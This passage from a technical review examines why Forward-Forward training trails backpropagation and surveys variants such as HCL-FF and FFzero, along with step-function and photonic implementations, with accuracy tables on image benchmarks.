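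The other explanation is that deep layers represent all inputs in nearly the same way. The derivative of the goodness with respect to the outputs is 2h, so if every input produces almost the same pattern h, every input produces an error signal in almost the same direction. Backpropagation suffers less from this problem because two images with different labels have different output errors even when their hidden patterns are similar, and the chain rule carries that difference down to the hidden layer.

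The theorem behind this explanation assumes that each layer's weights are independent draws from one distribution and that the patterns are already nearly alike. If small differences between the patterns also shrink on average from layer to layer, the patterns become alike exponentially fast. This is again the ordered phase of an untrained network. Trained weights are not independent draws, so we can conclude little from the theorem about what happens later in training. The corresponding guarantee for backpropagation assumes that errors pass back through the network in almost the same way for every input, which is also most plausible near the start of training.

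The best direct evidence comes from Wu's group, who divided a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 into blocks, gave each block its own goodness objective and let gradients pass within each block. They also measured how many different directions the error signals covered.

| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy | Error directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
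| 3 | 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation from the label | | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Letting gradients cross more layers recovered most of the lost accuracy, so training locally does lower accuracy. The number of directions explains the loss less well, because accuracy rose by 14 points between two and four layers per block while the number of directions hardly changed. The remaining seven points of the loss must have another cause, since gradients cross every layer within a single block. Goodness seems to be a poorer objective than predicting the label.

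Another test gave all the directions in each update equal strength, much as the Muon optimiser does. Forward-Forward's accuracy on a three-layer network rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points behind backpropagation. The claim that the gap grows with depth also has weak support, since the gap stayed between 31 and 33 points in the comparison of three depths above.

### Variants that narrow the gap

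The most accurate recent variants keep the name Forward-Forward but train each layer on the class labels. In *HCL-FF*, each class has its own group of channels in every layer, and the layer learns to make the correct class's group the most active. Early layers only have to distinguish broad groups of classes, while later layers distinguish finer ones. A second objective pulls together the normalised activity patterns for images of the same class, so that a pattern's direction carries information as well as its length. With this objective, normalisation lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on the last layer by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

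| Dataset | DeeperForward | HCL-FF | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 70.1% | 76.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.0% | 48.5% | 64.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the gap is still 16 points. Part of the improvement on the other datasets came from stronger data augmentation.

In *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) measure each layer's goodness separately for each channel, for combinations of channels and for different parts of the image, then feed these measurements to a trained linear classifier for that layer. Their 16-layer network reached 73.0% on ImageNet-100, a set of full-size photographs in 100 classes, about 15 points below backpropagation. Letting gradients pass through blocks of four layers raised this to 84.0%, 3.6 points below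 backpropagation, and still used about half of its peak memory. They found the same trade-off as Wu's group, at a larger scale.

If training uses the running total of goodness, later layers can receive almost no signal because earlier layers have already separated the inputs. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) confirmed that this happens and fixed it, but found that it was not the main influence on accuracy.

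### Step functions between layers and inside them

Forward-Forward has a reputation for working with units that have no derivative. This is true of anything between one layer's objective and the next layer's input. No gradient crosses that gap, so it can contain a step function, or a physical device that nobody has modelled, without affecting how either layer computes its update.

If the step is inside the objective, the derivative for the weights is zero, as it was in backpropagation. When a layer's outputs are 0 or 1, its goodness is the number of units that are on. In the earlier network with one hidden unit, a weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the goodness is 0 and stays 0 if the weight rises to 0.3. With sign units, every output squares to 1, so a layer of 100 units has a goodness of 100 for every positive or negative example. A substitute derivative would move the weights of such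 a layer but could not change its goodness.

Measuring goodness on the totals before the step restores the gradient, because the sum of squared totals is smooth. But goodness trains the size of the totals, and a sign unit passes on only their signs, so the next layer would receive patterns that the objective had not directly shaped. This would be an extreme form of the loss that Yao's group found after normalisation. An objective based on the direction of the totals should suit step units better.

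The other two methods fail in a similar way. If a classifier takes a step layer's outputs as input, the classifier learns but the layer's weights do not, so each level amounts to Rosenblatt's perceptron. In NoProp, a step layer would stop the layers below it from learning, but only those in its own block, since the other blocks do not depend on its gradient.

Spiking versions of Forward-Forward show the same division. *Backpropagation-free Spiking Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) computes goodness from spike counts, so it needs surrogate gradients inside each layer. *FFGAF-SNN* (2025) treats the spiking units as a black box and uses no approximate gradients. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) uses random binary units. It also explains that Forward-Forward avoids weight transport because goodness adds up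 the units with fixed, equal weights, which leaves no learned output weights for a backward path to copy.

### FFzero: no derivatives inside the layer either

Even the derivative within a single layer is hard to compute in a physical network. Earlier Forward-Forward systems with acoustic, microwave or optical parts computed it on a digital processor. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FFzero, which replaces the derivative calculation with forward evaluations.

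Before training, FFzero gives every class a fixed random direction in each layer, called a prototype, and spaces the prototypes as far apart as possible. The goodness of a class is the cosine of the angle between its prototype and the layer's totals before the activation function. The layer learns to make the correct class's goodness exceed every other class's by a margin of 0.3. Layers train in order, with the earlier ones frozen so that the inputs to the layer being trained do not change. The network's prediction is the majority vote of its layers.

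To update a layer, FFzero shifts all the layer's weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, as MeZO does. It compares the layer's own objective at the two points rather than the whole network's loss.

Training one layer at a time helps because perturbation estimates get noisier as the number of weights grows. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,000 weights however deep the network is, while a whole MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units has about 170,000. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, perturbing the whole network at once gave lower accuracy with each added layer, until it was close to guessing. FFzero's accuracy hardly fell with up to ten layers. Ordinary backpropagation and layerwise training with exact derivatives were both more accurate than FFzero.

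The photonic test used a software simulation of two meshes of interferometers, devices that split and recombine beams of light. Each mesh had 784 inputs and 784 outputs, and an electro-optical component between the two meshes was the activation function. FFzero adjusted the phase shifts in each mesh using the light intensity at its outputs, without a model of that component. On MNIST, FFzero was much more accurate than perturbing both meshes together.

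The fully connected and convolutional tests used ReLU units, so FFzero is still untested with step units. The design should allow them, because a step function in place of the ReLU would come after the layer measures its goodness. Small perturbations would therefore still change the objective, whereas in an ordinary step network they usually leave it unchanged. The next layer would receive only the signs of the totals, but the prototypes train the direction of those totals, and in a wide layer the signs preserve most of that information.
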